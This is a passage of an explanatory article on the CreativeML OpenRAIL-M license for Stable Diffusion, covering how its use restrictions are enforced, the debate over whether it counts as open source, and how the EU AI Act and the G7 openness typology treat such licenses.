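A public authority doesn't face most of these obstacles. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that created intimate images of people without their consent, using modified open models. The city doesn't have to own the weights or show that the operators accepted a license. It can also sue over the harm to the people in the pictures, whereas a licensor would have to argue mainly about its own rights.

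A restriction can't be enforced unless someone notices the violation. Open source projects find violations through automated scans, manual code reviews and community reports. McDuff and colleagues consider the existing tools inadequate and suggest building on community reports with a public complaint system. They also mention model fingerprints and watermarks in outputs as possible ways to trace violations. Even a reliable watermark would show only which model made an image. Many of the restrictions in Attachment A depend on the user's purpose, which an investigator would have to establish from other evidence.

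### The case for unenforced terms

Supporters can accept much of this and still find the licenses useful. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and know that somebody could find them and hold them to account. In August 2026, *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, advised businesses to check a model's license for restrictions before deploying it. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a company may prefer to comply even if it would probably win in court, because litigation is slow and expensive. They also cite research finding that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law wouldn't enforce.

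A license can also support action outside court. A developer can ask a violator to stop, and some programmers corrected their projects when Wang and colleagues told them about license conflicts. A hosting platform can remove a model without a court order and cite the license as its reason. But these methods work only when the violation is visible and the platform or violator is willing to cooperate.

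The restrictions could also most deter some of the least harmful uses. Attachment A is unlikely to stop somebody who wants to humiliate a former partner. A hospital that wants to illustrate a leaflet, or a police department that wants a sketch of a suspect, will probably ask its lawyers and may decide not to use the model. Henderson and Lemley argue that terms of use may similarly discourage good-faith research into a model's safety while doing little to stop bad actors. They also worry that the terms create a false sense of security.

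Another defense is that licenses are a stopgap while legislation catches up. The Conversation's *A way to freely share technology and stop it being misused* presents OpenRAIL licenses as an existing tool that could help alongside new laws such as the EU's AI Act. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise concludes that the licenses can express expectations about responsible use, but can't control harm on their own and should complement broader oversight. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to prohibit, since laws, unlike a company's terms, are subject to public debate. But they concede that private terms have one lasting advantage. If courts upheld the terms, a developer could use them to prohibit some hate speech and disinformation that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning.

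California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to embed hidden marks in AI-generated content to identify its source. If they license their system, the contract must require licensees to preserve its ability to add these marks. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the contract term will achieve much for open models. But the duty to stop after revocation comes from the statute itself, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

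## Whether the license is open source

The RAIL Initiative, which created the license family, agrees with critics that it isn't open source. Its *FAQ* states that "THESE ARE NOT OPEN SOURCE LICENSES", because they restrict use. The group still calls the OpenRAIL licenses "open", since people can reuse, adapt, share and sell the material for any purpose that isn't on the list of prohibited uses. The two sides still disagree about whether those permissions are enough to call the licenses "open", and whether the restrictions are justified.

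### Competing definitions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that approves software licenses, maintains the Open Source Definition. Under its sixth criterion, a license must not restrict anyone from using a program in a specific field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. Restrictions 10 and 11 are enough to make CreativeML OpenRAIL-M fail this criterion, because they limit uses in medicine and law enforcement, which are fields of endeavor. A license that prohibited only harassment would be harder to judge, because harassment is hardly a field of endeavor.

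The Free Software Foundation applies an older test, which requires that users be free to run a program for any purpose ("freedom 0"), study it, change it and redistribute it. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program that doesn't give users these freedoms is "nonfree" or "proprietary". CreativeML OpenRAIL-M fails this test more plainly than the OSI's, because even a ban on harassment limits the purposes for which people can run the model.

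Both definitions were written for programs, but weights are only numbers. In a mailing-list message from GNU (2023), the writer concluded that weights should have a free license because they help control what the system does, whether they are more like data or like compiled code.

The OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share every component of an AI system except the training data. For the data, developers must provide enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) concludes that the definition is incompatible with RAIL terms. Stable Diffusion's license fails the definition because it restricts use, regardless of how much the team disclosed about the training images.

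"Open weights" is a looser term that in everyday use means anyone can download the weights, which has been true of Stable Diffusion since August 2022. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M meets this standard and the RAIL Initiative's own, but fails the other three.

### The comparison with copyleft

A license can bind later users and still be open source. Anyone who distributes a program under the GNU General Public License (GPL), modified or not, must supply the source code and give recipients the same rights. Lawyers call this copyleft. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* explains that copyleft protects later users' freedoms by preventing anyone from making an improved version proprietary. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative compares copyleft with its own requirement that distributors pass on the use restrictions.

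The GPL and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M pass on their terms in a similar way, but the terms are very different. The GPL sets terms for sharing a program and leaves people free to run it as they like, while Attachment A of CreativeML OpenRAIL-M restricts use even by somebody who never shares anything. If Stable Diffusion were under the GPL, a police officer could use it to draw a suspect, and a hospital could use it to illustrate its insulin leaflet. A company that sold an improved version would have to let its customers modify and share it. Under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the company can forbid its customers to share the improved version, but it can't let the police use it to draw suspects.

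The technology lawyer Luis Villa points out another difference in an essay on the website of the software company Sonar. In a copyleft project with many coauthors, it is very hard for anyone to change the license because nobody can rewrite all the code alone, which protects small contributors from large ones. But a company with enough money can train a new model from scratch without being bound by the old license. Villa saw a sign of this problem in a dispute over version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, when a Stability AI executive seemed to discuss the release without mentioning that the earlier license might bind the company.

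### Restrictions that repeat the law

Restriction 1 prohibits only what is already illegal, so it takes no freedom from people who would have obeyed the law anyway. Someone who breaks the law faces an additional claim from a private licensor, which may not be a great injustice if the law is a good one.

Restriction 1 prohibits any use of the model that violates an applicable law, even an unjust one. If a cartoonist lives in a country that bans pictures mocking its ruler and uses the model to make one, the cartoonist violates the license as well as the law. On one reading of paragraph 2, the cartoonist also loses the right to use the model anywhere, even after leaving the country. The GNU Project rejects license terms that require obedience to export regulations because they extend one government's rules to people outside its jurisdiction. Restriction 1 is milder, because it covers only laws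 that apply to the user, but it still makes obeying those laws a condition of using the model.

Other restrictions go beyond the law, and these mostly affect law-abiding people. For example, police sketches and medical leaflets are legal in most places, but the license forbids using the model to make them.

### The case for restricting use

The RAIL Initiative argues that a tool for diagnosing cancer faster can also be part of a powerful surveillance system. The developer mjg59 (2019) had made a similar point about ordinary software. Copyleft stops your neighbor from denying other people the right to share your code, but not from using the code to take away freedoms unrelated to software.

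The FSF's own philosophy partly supports this argument. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* defines freedom as being able to make decisions that affect mainly yourself, and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more than you. The essay uses this distinction to deny that developers have a right to choose any license they want, but it applies to users too. Someone who generates a sexual image of a classmate makes a decision that affects the classmate far more, so by this definition the user is exercising power. A movement that opposes power over others should care that the classmate had no say in the license.

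Villa defended the licenses on more practical grounds. Villa wrote that the license family didn't meet the Open Source Definition but might still be "the most important license of the next 3-5 years". Earlier ethical licenses had failed partly because no important software used them, whereas Stable Diffusion and BLOOM might be impossible to avoid. Lawyers had to learn the GPL because of Linux in much the same way. AI practitioners themselves also wanted the licenses, and Hugging Face included them in its license menu.

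Villa correctly predicted that RAILs would be adopted rapidly, but they later became less popular and never became for AI what the GPL was for software. Villa expected the ban on medical advice to influence hospitals, which have large compliance teams, but expected the ban on harassment to be "completely ineffective".

### The case against

In April 2026 the FSF's licensing and compliance manager called RAILs nonfree and unethical in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The manager argued that the restrictions prevent people from using programs for the common good and help companies market AI as ethical. The foundation would rather fight injustice by supporting free software publicly, releasing more of it under strong copyleft, and giving copyrights to organizations that can afford to enforce them.

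An older essay, the GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, describes what would happen if every developer added restrictions. A developer who hates spinach could allow a program to process any vegetable except spinach. Users would have to check the licenses of hundreds of components before each task, and the essay predicts that most would switch to proprietary systems instead.

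Combining models with different use restrictions is already a problem on a small scale. Someone who merges a model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M with one under BigScience's license has to pass on the restrictions of both, including the bans on impersonation and undisclosed machine-made content. This is manageable because the two lists of restrictions are nearly the same, but Villa warned that different communities would write different lists and asked whether people could still combine those communities' models.

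The restrictions also give licensors a kind of power that the FSF objects to. If users have fixed a model's limitations and want to use it for a prohibited purpose, the RAIL Initiative advises them to ask the licensor for a separate license. The hospital with the insulin leaflet would therefore need approval from a few developers who probably know less about medicine than its own doctors. The copyright line of CreativeML OpenRAIL-M ends with "and contributors", so the hospital might not know whom to ask.

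The foundation's other complaint is that RAILs don't require developers to release what users need to control an AI system, including the complete training inputs, training settings and source code. The complaint is correct, but it isn't an argument against use restrictions. The MIT and Apache licenses, which the FSF accepts as free, don't require anyone to release source code or training data. A developer could publish everything on the foundation's list and still prohibit harassment, or publish only the weights under Apache, with no use restrictions.

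The FSF has also been more flexible about withholding data than about restricting use. FOSS Force quotes its position that a machine learning application isn't free unless the training data and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms, but also its view that some nonfree applications may have valid moral reasons for withholding data. The FSF makes no such allowance for RAILs. According to a summary of the April statement, reposted in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), a license that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". Under that definition, other people's interests can't be weighed against the user's.

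### A possible middle position

In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an article for the OSI's website, Alek Tarkowski called the release of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion the symbolic birth of a field of open AI. Tarkowski, strategy director of the Open Future Foundation, a think tank for the open movement, was less concerned with whether a RAIL was really open than with whether the movement should revise its definitions and accept responsible licensing as "a flavor of open".

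Tarkowski had studied how developers used openly licensed photographs to train face recognition systems. The unethical uses were a side effect of people sharing their pictures freely. Tarkowski thought this illustrated a paradox, that openness can both challenge concentrations of power and help create them. But Tarkowski didn't assume that use restrictions were the solution, and cited John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who considered them ineffective. The article proposed governing datasets and other parts of AI systems as a commons, with licensing as only one tool.

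The OSI had the chance to adopt a broader definition in 2024 and didn't take it. Governments have been less consistent.

### Where the label matters

Whether a license counts as open source affects a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. The act exempts providers of general-purpose AI models from some duties if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. These providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks.

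The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address use restrictions in two passages that are hard to reconcile. The Commission first says that a qualifying license should restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M clearly does not meet this condition. Four paragraphs later, however, the Commission allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act*, also reads this as permission for some use restrictions.

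Parts of Attachment A could pass the second test. The bans on exploiting minors and on discrimination protect fundamental rights and are unlike the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms: non-commercial licenses, bans on redistribution, limits based on the number of users, and separate licenses for particular commercial uses. The revenue threshold in Stability AI's later Community License would therefore be a much bigger problem than the restrictions in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

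Other parts look disproportionate. The ban on medical advice has no exception for professional review, and "disparaging" someone rarely endangers public safety. The Commission doesn't explain whether one excessive restriction disqualifies the whole license. A cautious provider whose license has all eleven restrictions would not rely on the exemption, although a provider with a shorter list might have a good case for it.

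The original Stable Diffusion may not need the open-source exemption. The European Commission treats an image generator as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developers reported 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. At the chips' top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^23, but training usually runs at less than half that speed, which would put the model just under the threshold. Most people who fine-tune it don't need the exemption either, because the Commission generally counts them as providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

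The exemption matters more for larger models such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and is well above the threshold. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, took a stricter view of the label in a non-binding text that they approved in Paris on May 29, 2026. G7 (2026) describes openness as a spectrum and divides it into four levels:

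- "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, the code for running and training the model, and all the training data, free of charge and under an open source license.
- "Open Source AI" allows developers to withhold training data that they legally or technically can't share, if they describe it in detail.
- "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code for running the model, but still under an open source license.
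- "Weights Available AI" includes the same components under a license with commercial, geographical or use-case restrictions.

Stable Diffusion under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M belongs on the lowest level of the typology, along with models that are free only for non-commercial users, even though many people would call it an open-weight model. The typology therefore does not reflect the distinction that the RAIL Initiative introduced the prefix "Open" to make. The ministers ask developers who call a model "open" to state which components they have released and whether restrictions apply, which a developer can easily do for an OpenRAIL model.

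The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped draft the G7 ministers' text over three months. In its own account, the OSI (2026) describes "Weights Available" as the label for models with "proprietary licensing", a harsher term than the ministers used. It also notes that the G7 text is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition about when developers can withhold training data.

McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, favors highly open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". Yet the G7 ministers put models with such licenses on the lowest level while France held the G7 presidency.
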